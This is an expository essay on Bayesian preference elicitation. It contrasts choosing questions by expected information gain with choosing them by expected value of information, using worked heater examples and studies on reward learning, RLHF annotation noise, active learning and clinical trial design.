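# Learning what people want: choosing questions for information or for decisions

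## Questions to people as designed experiments

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions. Decision analysts and market researchers have practised it for decades. Recommender systems do it when they show a viewer two films and ask which one looks better. AI developers do it on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score, called the reward, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In all these settings, a person or a program has to decide which question to ask next.

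Statisticians treat that decision as the design of an experiment. Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe a Minnesota laboratory that measured the potency of a drug in 54 similar experiments, usually with ten mice at each of six evenly spaced doses. The laboratory chose that layout for convenience, so a statistician will want to know whether other doses would have been more informative. A question to a person has the same structure. The pair of options corresponds to the dose, the answer is the outcome, and the person's preferences are the unknown quantity. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) sets up the problem this way.

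Two traditions differ on what makes a design good, and both go back to the British statistician Dennis Lindley. In 1956 Lindley proposed judging an experiment by the information it yields on average. In 1972, building on work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, he described choosing an experiment as the first half of a two-part decision. The experimenter chooses an experiment, sees the data, and then chooses an action, and the whole process is judged by the payoff of that action.

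### Why the questions need choosing

People's answers cost money, and many are unusable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. The researchers paid participants 14 US dollars an hour for sessions of about half an hour. They collected 972 first-time judgments, discarded 151 for poor quality, and built their model on the 291 in which a participant had called one answer much better than the other, fewer than a third of the total. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics of RLHF, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude from the price of feedback that developers should choose which comparisons to buy, and from which annotators, as carefully as an experimenter chooses doses.

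The researchers dropped the milder judgments because those were noisy. Ten participants, a small sample, repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68% of the time overall, 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored the same neutral chatbot answer 87 one time and 54 another. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4% of labels are noisy in one public collection of comparisons and 47.8% in another. The second estimate is somewhat doubtful, because a collection with half of its two-way labels wrong at random would hold no signal, and a method that flags suspicious labels cannot easily tell a mistake from a real difference in taste.

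A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so even a careful answer reveals little. Suppose that what a passenger wants from a self-driving car can be described by a few weights, one on speed, one on keeping to the lane and one on distance from other cars. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space. When the passenger prefers one trajectory to another, every set of weights that would have scored the other trajectory higher becomes less likely or is ruled out. If every possible passenger would choose the same trajectory, the answer removes nothing. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) describe a program that generates the pair of trajectories whose answer should remove the most volume from the space. In a driving simulation, it reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose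 their questions.

A false answer here removes the region that contains the person's true preferences. Bayesian methods lower that region's probability instead of removing it, but this only partly solves the problem. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reports that methods in this family remain highly vulnerable to false answers unless their designers guard against them.

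### The terms of the problem

Write θ for the parameters, the unknown numbers that describe how much each option is worth to the person. Before any question, the system holds a probability distribution over them, the prior:

$$p(\theta) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_\theta p(\theta) = 1.$$

A query *q* brings an answer *y*. The response model, $p(y \mid \theta, q)$, gives the probability of each answer for a person with parameters θ. For a choice between two options *x* and *x′* with utilities *u*, the usual one is logistic:

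$$P(x \text{ over } x' \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[u(x;\theta) - u(x';\theta)]}}.$$

The number β sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they almost always choose the better option. With β = 1, the person chooses the better option 73% of the time when its advantage is one unit and 88% of the time when it is two. Under this formula, the result of the repeat test above is less discouraging. If every answer is an independent draw and all comparisons are equally hard, people who agree with themselves 68% of the time are picking the option they like better about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

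The formula uses only the difference in utility between two options, so adding five units to every option changes no answers. Comparisons can therefore reveal how far one option is ahead of another, but never how good either is in absolute terms. Another weakness, which Liu and colleagues point out, is that a single β per person assumes someone is equally reliable on every subject, while an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and careless on others.

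Once the answer is in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid y, q) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta, q)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(y \mid \theta', q)\,p(\theta')}.$$

So far nothing has said what the answers are for. That takes a menu, the set of actions from which the system will finally choose, and a decision loss, the cost of each action for each value of the parameters. The loss is just utility with the sign reversed:

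$$\mathcal{A} = \{a_1, \dots, a_k\}, \qquad \ell(a, \theta) = -U(a, \theta).$$

The Bayes act is the item on the menu with the lowest expected loss under current beliefs:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid y, q)\,\ell(a, \theta).$$

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a belief is, in bits when the logarithm has base two:

$$H[p] = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta).$$

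A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The formula for entropy doesn't include the options a decision-maker can choose from or the loss from choosing badly. Most of the disagreement between those who choose questions for information and those who choose them for decisions comes from this omission.

### A worked example: safety and colour

An assistant has to buy a user one of two heaters. Heater A is stronger but has no automatic cut-off. It is worth 0 to a user with a safety need, such as a toddler in the house, and 10 to any other user. Heater B has the cut-off and is worth 6 either way. The assistant puts the probability of a safety need at 0.2. The user also prefers either red or blue, with equal probability, but both heaters come only in white, so this preference doesn't affect the value of either. The assistant may ask one question,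 which the user will answer truthfully and without error.

If the assistant asks nothing, the expected utilities are

$$EU(A) = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8, \qquad EU(B) = 6,$$

and the Bayes act is to buy A.

Now let it ask about safety. With probability 0.8 the user reports no need, and the assistant buys A, worth 10. With probability 0.2 the user reports one, and the assistant switches to B, worth 6. On average that comes to

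$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2,$$

a gain of 1.2. The same number comes out more directly: one time in five the answer changes the purchase, and each change saves 6. As for information, the answer removes all doubt about the safety need, and that doubt had an entropy of

$$-0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}.$$

A question about colour removes a full bit of uncertainty, because red and blue were equally likely, but it doesn't change what the assistant buys. Whether the user says red or blue, the expected value is still 8 for A and 6 for B, so the assistant buys A and the gain from asking is 0.

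| Question | Information (bits) | Expected utility of the purchase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Do you have a safety need? | 0.72 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Do you prefer red or blue? | 1 | 8 | 0 |

An assistant that maximises expected information gain (EIG), the expected fall in entropy, asks about colour, while one that maximises the expected value of information (EVOI), the expected rise in the utility of the best decision, asks about safety.

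Changing the stakes can change a question's value for the decision without changing how much information it yields. Suppose heater A were dangerous enough to be worth −90 to a user with a safety need. Without a question, the assistant would now choose B, with a payoff of 6. A question about safety would again raise the average payoff to 9.2, so its value would rise from 1.2 to 3.2, but it would still yield 0.72 bits. Greater uncertainty does not always make a question more valuable either. With the original payoffs, the safety question is worth most (2.4) when the probability of a need is 0.4, the point at which A and B have the same expected payoff. At 0.5, where entropy peaks, its value has fallen to 2.

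Information gain picks the right question if it is measured on the safety need alone, so a defender of it could reasonably object that colour should not have been among the parameters. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the quantity to learn about need not be the full set of model parameters and can be almost anything, including the location of a function's optimum. But the assistant can only know to focus on the safety need if it already knows what is in the shop, and using that knowledge to choose what to learn about already takes the decision into account.

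The value of a question also tells the assistant when to stop asking. If a question takes the equivalent of 1.2 units of the user's time and patience, it is no longer worth asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language-model agents this rule for jobs such as recommending flights and shopping online: estimate the gain from each possible question, subtract a penalty for asking it, ask the best one if the result is positive, and otherwise act. In 18 of 20 conditions, the agents did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. The alternatives were mostly different rules for when to stop, such as asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, so the result is little evidence about which question to ask. In one guessing game, at the highest penalty per question, the agent scored −0.96 when silence would have scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs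 should not do worse than silence on average, so the probabilities the language model supplied were probably inaccurate.

### Where the positions part

The disagreement over what to measure is partly about whether there is a particular decision to make. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, choose survey questions by expected information gain to estimate accurately what a population prefers, with no particular decision to make afterwards. Researchers who do have a decision to make raise similar objections to this criterion. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, observe that in recommender systems, often only a small part of the available information is relevant to the recommendation. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental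 Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, make the same point about epidemic control and drug dosing, where only some directions in parameter space matter to the objective and reducing uncertainty along the others need not improve the decision.

Researchers in both camps disagree about how far ahead to look. In the heater example it makes no difference, because an assistant with two questions would ask both, in either order. With a long list of possible questions the order matters a lot, and finding the best adaptive sequence is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) cites this difficulty as the reason its robot picks each question greedily, as if it were the last. Picking greedily can take more questions overall. When Vendrov and colleagues simulated film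 recommendations, the method with the best first question needed nine questions to bring regret (the gap between the recommended film and the user's true favourite) down to about a tenth of its starting value, while several rivals needed five or six. In *Action-BED*, Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) instead train a neural network to plan the whole series of questions around the action at the end.

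Sometimes nobody is sure what the final decision will be. Suppose the shop starts offering both heaters in red and blue, and the right colour adds 3 to the user's utility. An assistant that guesses the colour is right half the time, so the colour question is now worth 1.5, more than the 1.2 for safety. An assistant still working from the old menu would ask about safety instead. The user might also take the answers to a different shop, where the salesman has their own way of choosing a heater. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) study this situation in general in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*. They score each design by the experimenter's expected loss when somebody else chooses the action by their own rule. When several rules are possible, they either average over them or prepare for the worst one. They prove that under some of these rules, more informative data lead to worse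 decisions.

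## The case for asking the most informative question

*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) considers experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Lindley took the measure from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which treats a received signal as evidence about the message sent. Lindley replaced the message with the unknown parameters and the signal with the data. On this view, an experiment is good if the experimenter expects it to greatly reduce their uncertainty.

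Informativeness became the standard criterion in Bayesian design. Rainforth and colleagues call it the most commonly used approach and typically the best-performing one, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also reports that it is widely used. Applying it to questions about preferences means treating what a person wants as a fact to find out, regardless of how the answer will be used.

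### Two forms of the same quantity

Expected information gain is the entropy of the parameters before the question, minus the entropy that should remain on average after the answer:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[p(\theta)] - \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, H[p(\theta \mid y, q)].$$

Here $p(y \mid q)$ is the probability that the system gives to answer *y* before it asks, averaged over everything it believes about the person. The same number comes out if we swap the roles of parameters and answer:

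$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[p(y \mid q)] - \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, H[p(y \mid \theta, q)].$$

The two formulas agree because Bayes' rule makes $p(\theta \mid y, q)/p(\theta)$ equal to $p(y \mid \theta, q)/p(y \mid q)$. Averaging the logarithm of the first ratio gives the upper formula, and averaging that of the second gives the lower one.

The lower formula is more instructive because it shows that a question scores highly when the system cannot predict the answer but the person, who knows their own preferences, can answer without hesitation. In the heater example the user never made mistakes, so the information in each question was the entropy of its answer, 0.72 bits for safety and 1 bit for colour. Suppose instead that the user slips one time in five. The answer about colour still has an entropy of 1 bit, but 0.72 bits come from the slips and only 0.28 bits are information about the user. The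 information from the safety question falls from 0.72 to 0.18 bits.

It is also the easier formula to compute. A reward function may have thousands of parameters, which makes the entropy of a belief about all of them hard to estimate, but a choice between two options has only two possible answers. A program can sample parameter values, work out the probability of each answer under each of them, and average. When outcomes are continuous, the same calculation needs one simulation nested inside another, which two-option questions mostly avoid. Rainforth and colleagues think the computation this nesting requires has arguably been the biggest barrier to the method's use.

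### From information gain to D-optimal design

Statisticians who plan regression experiments had criteria of their own, built on matrices, and one of the best known turns out to be information gain in a special case. Suppose the person gives numerical ratings instead of choices. Each row of a matrix *X* describes one option, the rating is a weighted sum of the option's features plus noise, and both the prior and the noise are Gaussian:

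$$y = X\theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \theta \sim N(m, S), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

After the ratings are in, the belief about the weights is again Gaussian, with covariance

$$V = \left(S^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2} X^\top X\right)^{-1}.$$

The ratings *y* do not appear in *V*. The experimenter therefore knows before asking how uncertain the final belief will be, and there is nothing left to average over. A Gaussian belief about *d* weights has entropy $\tfrac12 \log_2[(2\pi e)^d \det V]$, so subtracting the posterior's entropy from the prior's gives

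$$\text{EIG}(X) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\det S}{\det V} = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left[\det S \cdot \det\!\left(S^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2} X^\top X\right)\right].$$

Since *S* is fixed, the best design maximises the determinant on the right. This criterion is called Bayesian D-optimality. If the prior is so vague that $S^{-1}$ hardly matters, it reduces to the classical rule of maximising $\det X^\top X$. The region of plausible weights is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $\sqrt{\det V}$, so each bit of information gained halves that volume.

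An experimenter wants to learn two weights, speed and comfort, and has a budget of two ratings. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and each rating has a noise variance of 1. If both ratings concern speed, the determinant is 3 × 1 = 3 and the gain is 0.79 bits. If one concerns speed and the other comfort, the determinant is 2 × 2 = 4 and the gain is 1 bit. The gain is smaller when both concern speed because the second rating partly repeats what the experimenter learned from the first.

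Lindley's 1956 paper already covered regression. Stone generalised that treatment in 1959 and compared it with Gustav Elfving's rival criterion, the sum of the variances of the separate estimates. When people make choices instead of giving ratings, the equivalence with D-optimality is only approximate. Under the logistic response model, how much a comparison reveals depends on how close the two options are in that person's preferences, so the D-optimal question depends on the preferences it is meant to uncover. Rainforth and colleagues list the usual workarounds, which are to simplify the model, plug in a guess, or average over a prior, and they note that averaging over a prior is arguably already a Bayesian approach.

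### What its supporters claim for it

In the textbook procedure, a scientist writes down a utility function and chooses the experiment with the highest expected utility. José Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) points out that scientists typically have no clear idea of their utility, but can still choose experiments by information gain. Bernardo then showed that information gain is itself an expected utility for someone whose task is to report a probability distribution. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts that Lindley similarly counted information as the payoff, which later let him fit his 1956 criterion into a general theory of decisions.

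This argument is weaker for preferences than for physics. A model of a person's choices already includes that person's utility function, though the system using it may not know which options will be available. A company that collects comparisons before deciding what to build is in the scientist's position, whereas an assistant helping someone choose a heater in a shop already knows the options.

Supporters also point out that gains in information add up over successive questions:

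$$\text{EIG}(q_1, q_2) = \text{EIG}(q_1) + \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid q_1)\, \text{EIG}(q_2 \mid y_1).$$

Safety and colour together yield 1.72 bits in either order. Fraser (1965), in *On Information in Statistics*, noted that most theories of information treat additivity as essential. But entropy shares this property with measures built on a decision-maker's utility, as DeGroot established in *Changes in Utility as Information*. For those measures, the total improvement in the best decision is the sum of the improvements at each step.

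If each answer depends only on the person's parameters and on independent noise, information has diminishing returns, meaning that a question fixed in advance yields on average no more information after other answers than it would have at the start. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) lists this among the well-known properties of Lindley's measure. Decision value doesn't always diminish this way. Suppose two flatmates are each equally likely, independently, to want the flat cool or warm. A heater with one thermostat is worth 10 if they agree and 0 if they don't, and a heater with two thermostats is worth 6 either way. Without asking any questions, the assistant buys the one with two thermostats. Asking one flatmate doesn't change that choice, since the odds of agreement stay even, so a rule based on immediate improvement gives the question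 a value of 0 and stops. Asking both raises the expected payoff from 6 to 8. A rule based on information asks both, because each answer provides one bit. I think this is the strongest practical argument for using information when questions have to be chosen one at a time.

Expected information gain does not depend on how the parameters are expressed, although entropy does. Stating a preferred distance in feet instead of metres adds 1.71 bits to the entropy of any belief about it, but the prior and posterior entropies rise equally, so the difference between them is unchanged. A nonlinear change of scale, such as taking logarithms, may shift the entropy of a single posterior by more or less than that of the prior, but the shifts agree on average over the answers because the posteriors average to the prior. Many older criteria lack this property. A question that minimises the squared error in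 a weight may not minimise the squared error in its logarithm, so a designer using squared error has to choose between the two scales.

Another argument is that informative data serve users with different aims. Lindley contrasted information gain with the work of David Blackwell, who had asked when one experiment is at least as good as another for every possible decision. Blackwell found that this holds when the worse experiment is a blurred copy of the better one. For example, a reliable answer about colour is better than one that is wrong one time in five, whatever the data are for, because anyone with the reliable answer could produce the unreliable one by randomly flipping it one time in five. Information gain and decision value both respect this ordering, but it does not rank most pairs of questions. It does not rank safety against colour, because a shop with only white heaters should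 ask about safety, while a paint shop should ask about colour. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observes that there is no universal agreement even on what qualifies as a measure of information. Not knowing the users is a good reason to avoid aiming too narrowly, but it is not a reason to choose Shannon's entropy over other measures.

### How information gain entered reward learning

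Robotics researchers came to the criterion by way of a rule with a flaw, the volume removal of Sadigh and colleagues. When people answer with some noise, an answer *y* multiplies the probability of each set of weights by $p(y \mid \theta, q)$, which leaves a total of $p(y \mid q)$ and removes the rest. The expected volume removed is therefore

$$1 - \sum_y p(y \mid q)^2.$$

With two options, this formula reaches its maximum of ½ whenever the system assigns both answers equal probability. Unlike information gain, it does not subtract the person's own uncertainty.

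Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives the highest possible score to a question comparing two identical trajectories, because both answers are equally likely. Yet nobody can answer such a question, and it reveals nothing. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimisation is hard, so search programs got stuck on questions that scored lower but were more useful.

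Their example is a robot learning how fast a user wants it to move its arm, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the user's favourite. Offering 4.9 against 5.1 splits the possible users in half just as evenly as offering 2 against 8, so volume removal gives both questions a score of ½ and may ask either. Suppose that utility falls by one unit for each metre per second away from the favourite and that β = 1. Information gain is then about 0.007 bits for 4.9 against 5.1 and about 0.76 bits for 2 against 8, more than a hundred times as much.

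Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on four tasks: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching among obstacles. For each task, they simulated 100 users with random weights and picked questions from 500,000 random candidates. They measured learning by the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks. Simulated users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers to its questions, depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. Allowing users to answer "about equal" reduced these averages to 1.1 to 1.7 for information gain and 2.0 to 2.8 for volume removal.

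They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for the physical robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order, and after each one rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice was. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, a significant difference in the two simulations. At the end of the simulations, they saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one based on the information-gain questions (p < 0.05). *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports the same pattern.

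This is good evidence against volume removal. It is weaker evidence for information gain in general, because the cosine score measures the parameters themselves, which are what information gain is designed to learn. Only the final comparison of trajectories concerned behaviour, and it involved 15 people and included no decision-based rule. In later tests that score behaviour, criteria aimed at behaviour have beaten information gain.

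Bıyık and colleagues also offer a guarantee for picking questions greedily. Three times as many questions as the best possible sequence should yield 95% of its information. The theorem behind this covers questions chosen in advance. It does not automatically extend to their robot, which picks each question after hearing the last answer, because an answer can make a later question more informative. For example, if a user mentions visiting grandchildren, the probability of a safety need may rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the safety question then yields 1 bit instead of 0.72.

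Their robot stops asking when no question yields more bits than it costs, so somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. The researchers tuned the cost on simulated users so that questioning would end at about the point where learning levelled off. That is sensible, but setting a cost brings back part of the utility function that information gain was supposed to make unnecessary.

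### What counts as a parameter

The main objection to information gain is that the model's designer can push any topic to the top of the list by describing it in finer detail. In the heater example, suppose the user is equally likely to prefer scarlet, crimson, navy or sky blue, instead of just red or blue. A question about the shade now yields 2 bits, and with 1,024 equally likely shades it would yield 10. The safety question still yields 0.72 bits. But the heaters come only in white, so knowing the user's favorite shade doesn't help them choose a heater.

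Invariance does not help here, because it covers only relabelling, where each old value corresponds to exactly one new value. Splitting red into scarlet and crimson is not relabelling, because it adds a distinction that the old model did not have.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, give an extreme case. They want to predict a function at inputs between 0 and 1, and they model it with a Gaussian process, which lets the function take nearly unrelated values at distant points. They consider observing it at *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on up to *M*². With their settings, each observation adds about half a bit of information about the function, so the total grows without limit as *M* increases, while the information about the function at inputs between 0 and 1 approaches zero. This is like asking a user about 100 degrees, then 200, then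 300, when the system will only ever set the thermostat between 18 and 22.

How much it matters whether questions target a model's parameters or its predictions depends on the model. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that in a linear model, learning about one usually means learning about the other. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that, in the models they studied, the design that is best for parameters loses much less information about predictions than the design that is best for predictions loses about parameters. Someone with only a few weights to learn can therefore reasonably choose questions that target the parameters. Neural networks have many redundant parameters, so the same approach can use up the whole budget of questions on parameters that barely affect predictions.

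### Information about a chosen quantity

Defenders of information gain reply that the designer should measure information about something that matters. Bickford Smith and colleagues choose future predictions. In terms of questions to a person, the designer specifies a distribution $p_*$ over target questions $q_*$, those whose answers $y_*$ the system will later need to predict, and scores a candidate by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about them:

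$$\text{EPIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q_* \sim p_*}\Big[ H[p(y_* \mid q_*)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\, H[p(y_* \mid q_*, q, y)] \Big].$$

EPIG stands for expected predictive information gain. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay's 1992 work. If the target question is which of the two white heaters the user would pick, the safety question yields 0.72 bits and the colour question yields 0, however many shades there are.

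Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the rule on classification problems, where the questions are requests for labels. On a synthetic problem with 100,000 inputs to choose from and a budget of 50 labels, the predictive rule did well, but maximising information about the parameters did worse than choosing at random because it selected the most extreme inputs. On three standard datasets, the predictive rule did clearly better in some cases and tied in others. In three tests with handwritten digits, its lead was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits. It still performed strongly when the researchers drew the target inputs from the unsorted pool, which suggests that a rough idea of the target is often enough. None of these tests involved preferences, but people collecting comparisons also often face a large pool of mostly irrelevant items.

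Researchers have since applied the same idea to other targets. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) uses it to estimate the effect of a treatment on people with given characteristics. *When, Where, How* (2026) uses predictive information to choose examples for pretrained models for tabular data, and notes that an example's score is zero exactly when no possible label would change the prediction.

The reply answers the four-shades objection, but a designer who chooses which predictions matter, like one who chooses to measure only the safety need, is already considering what the answers are for. Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that, in classification, maximising their score amounts to minimising the expected cross-entropy loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens. A designer who maximises the score has therefore accepted a loss function in which the action is making a prediction.

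Predictive information may also lack diminishing returns. If the quantity of interest is whether the two flatmates agree, asking either of them alone yields 0 bits and asking both yields 1, so a greedy rule based on predictive information stops where the decision-based rule stopped. The designer also doesn't get the full benefit of aiming at a decision, because information about a prediction, like information about the parameters, is measured without regard to the stakes.

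## The case for asking the question that most improves the decision

Lindley built on Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 work to treat design as a two-part decision, in which the experimenter chooses an experiment and then an action. To take the stakes into account, the experimenter has to solve it backwards, working out which action would be best after each possible result, then how well those actions would turn out on average, and only then choosing the experiment. Chaloner and Verdinelli organise their review around this argument. They ask the experimenter to write down a utility function that reflects the purpose of the experiment, and derive the criterion for a good design from it.

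The purpose of an experiment can affect which design is best, even when the statistical model stays the same. Suppose a laboratory has to divide its subjects among several groups, either to compare some new treatments with a standard one or to trace the effect of rising doses of a single drug. Chaloner and Verdinelli note that a non-Bayesian planner would typically use the same design for both, although the best division of subjects may well differ.

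### Working backwards from the purchase

Take the safety question from the heater example again, but let the user answer it wrongly one time in five. The assistant begins with the purchase. If the user reports a safety need, the probability that they really have one rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Heater A is then worth 5 on average and heater B is worth 6, so the assistant buys B. If the user reports no need, the probability falls to about 0.06, A is worth about 9.4, and the assistant buys A. The user will report a need 32% of the time, so the average payoff is

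$$0.32 \times 6 + 0.68 \times 9.41 \approx 8.32.$$

Without a question the purchase was worth 8. The question is therefore worth 0.32, compared with 1.2 when the user never slipped.

In general, the Bayes risk of a query is the loss that remains, on average, when the system takes the best action after each answer:

$$\text{BR}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid y, q)\, \ell(a, \theta).$$

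The expected value of information is the amount by which the query lowers the loss:

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, \ell(a, \theta) - \text{BR}(q).$$

Before subtracting the burden of asking, this value is never negative, because the system could always ignore the answer and act as it would have without it. The value is zero when the same action is best after every answer. If the user in the example answered wrongly 30% of the time, the answer would still carry about 0.08 bits, but the assistant would buy A either way, so the question would be worth nothing. Even an assistant that knew everything about the user would average only 9.2 with these two heaters, so no interview, however long, can be worth more than 1.2.

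Lindley's version is more general than these formulas because its utility can depend on the experiment and the data as well as on the action and the parameters. The same calculation can therefore include the price of the mice or the user's patience.

### A trial of a lung sealant

In 1995, Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of only one case of someone formally using Bayesian ideas to design a real scientific experiment before running it. In *Clinical trial design as a decision problem*, Müller, Xu and Thall (2017) still called decision-theoretic designs rare in clinical trials. They describe one trial whose design was fairly close to decision-theoretic. It compared Progel, a gel sealant, with standard care for patients whose lungs leaked air after surgery.

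The trial's principal investigator gave a payoff to each possible time until the leak closed. Quick closure scored highly. Leaks that last beyond five days can mean longer drainage through a chest tube, more pain, a higher risk of infection and a longer stay in hospital, so the payoff fell steeply for slow closure. Averaging these payoffs over patients gives one number for each treatment, $V_1$ for Progel and $V_0$ for standard care. The utility of the final recommendation was then

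$$u(\text{Progel}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V_1 > V_0 + 18 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad u(\text{standard care}) = 1 - u(\text{Progel}).$$

The margin of 18 units represents the smallest difference that would matter clinically. The expected utility of recommending Progel is the probability that Progel clears the margin, so recommending it is best when that probability exceeds one half.

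This formula contains several judgments. Somebody had to decide how much worse a leak of ten days is than one of four, and how large an advantage justifies a new treatment. The formula also treats mistakenly recommending Progel and mistakenly recommending standard care as equally bad, and it gives no extra credit when Progel's advantage far exceeds the margin. A regulator or a patient might reasonably object to any of these choices.

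The team used the utility only for the final recommendation. Patients entered the trial in up to three cohorts, and after each of the first two the team had to decide whether to continue. To base those decisions on the utility, the team would have had to work backwards from the last cohort, averaging over every possible result at each stage and assuming the best decision after each result. Müller and colleagues considered the general calculation prohibitive. Instead, they stopped early if the probability that Progel cleared the margin fell below 0.05 or rose above 0.90. They had picked these cut-offs by simulating the trial under several pairs of values and comparing sample sizes and error rates. So the decision whether to collect more data, which corresponds to choosing a question, did not follow from the stated utility.

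Müller and colleagues nonetheless found physicians happy to supply utilities. The researchers showed them how a trial designed with their numbers would behave, and physicians who disliked the result changed the numbers. That makes the utility easier to trust, but it also weakens the idea that the utility comes first. If physicians adjust the utility until the error rates look right, then the error rates partly determine it.

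### When the utility is the unknown

In the lung trial, the team had a utility function but did not know what the treatments would do. A system that learns preferences usually has the opposite problem. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) treats the person's utility function as the random quantity, with a prior that could come from a database of earlier patients' utilities.

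In prenatal testing, a pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one is also more accurate and available earlier. The best choice depends heavily on how she feels about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians had often used one utility function for all patients, so they recommended testing for all women over 35. Asking each woman for her full utility function was hardly feasible, because a model of the decision had more than 70 possible outcomes.

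The traditional interview uses a standard gamble, a choice between some outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability *s* and the worst with probability 1 − *s*. If a woman takes the certain outcome, her utility for it is above *s*, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The interviewer varies *s* until she is indifferent, then starts again with the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues instead ask about the single gamble with the highest EVOI, update the distribution, and often move on to a different outcome straight away.

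Nearly all of the infinitely many values of *s* can be ignored. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent in the model, the expected utility of each testing strategy is a straight line when plotted against the utility of one outcome. The best strategy changes only where two lines cross, and Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable *s* is always at such a crossing. Suppose one strategy is best for women whose utility for an outcome is below 0.7 and another is best for the rest, while half of all women have a utility below 0.5. Asking about a gamble at 0.5 yields a full bit of information because it splits the population evenly. Asking about a gamble at 0.7 yields less information but is more valuable, because a woman's answer shows which strategy to recommend.

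### When to stop

As in the heater example, a question is worth asking only if its EVOI exceeds its cost. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives every question a cost that can include the mental effort of answering it, and then treats the whole interview as one decision problem. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of repeated choices by someone who cannot see the true state of the world. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function.) At each point the system either acts or asks. If *P* is its current belief and $P_y$ its belief after answer *y*, then the value of its position, leaving out Boutilier's discount for delay, is

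$$V(P) = \max\Big\{ \max_{a} EU(a \mid P),\; \max_q \Big[ -c(q) + \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, V(P_y) \Big] \Big\}.$$

The system stops when the left-hand term is larger. Solving this equation exactly is infeasible for most problems, so most systems compare the cost of the next question with its one-step EVOI.

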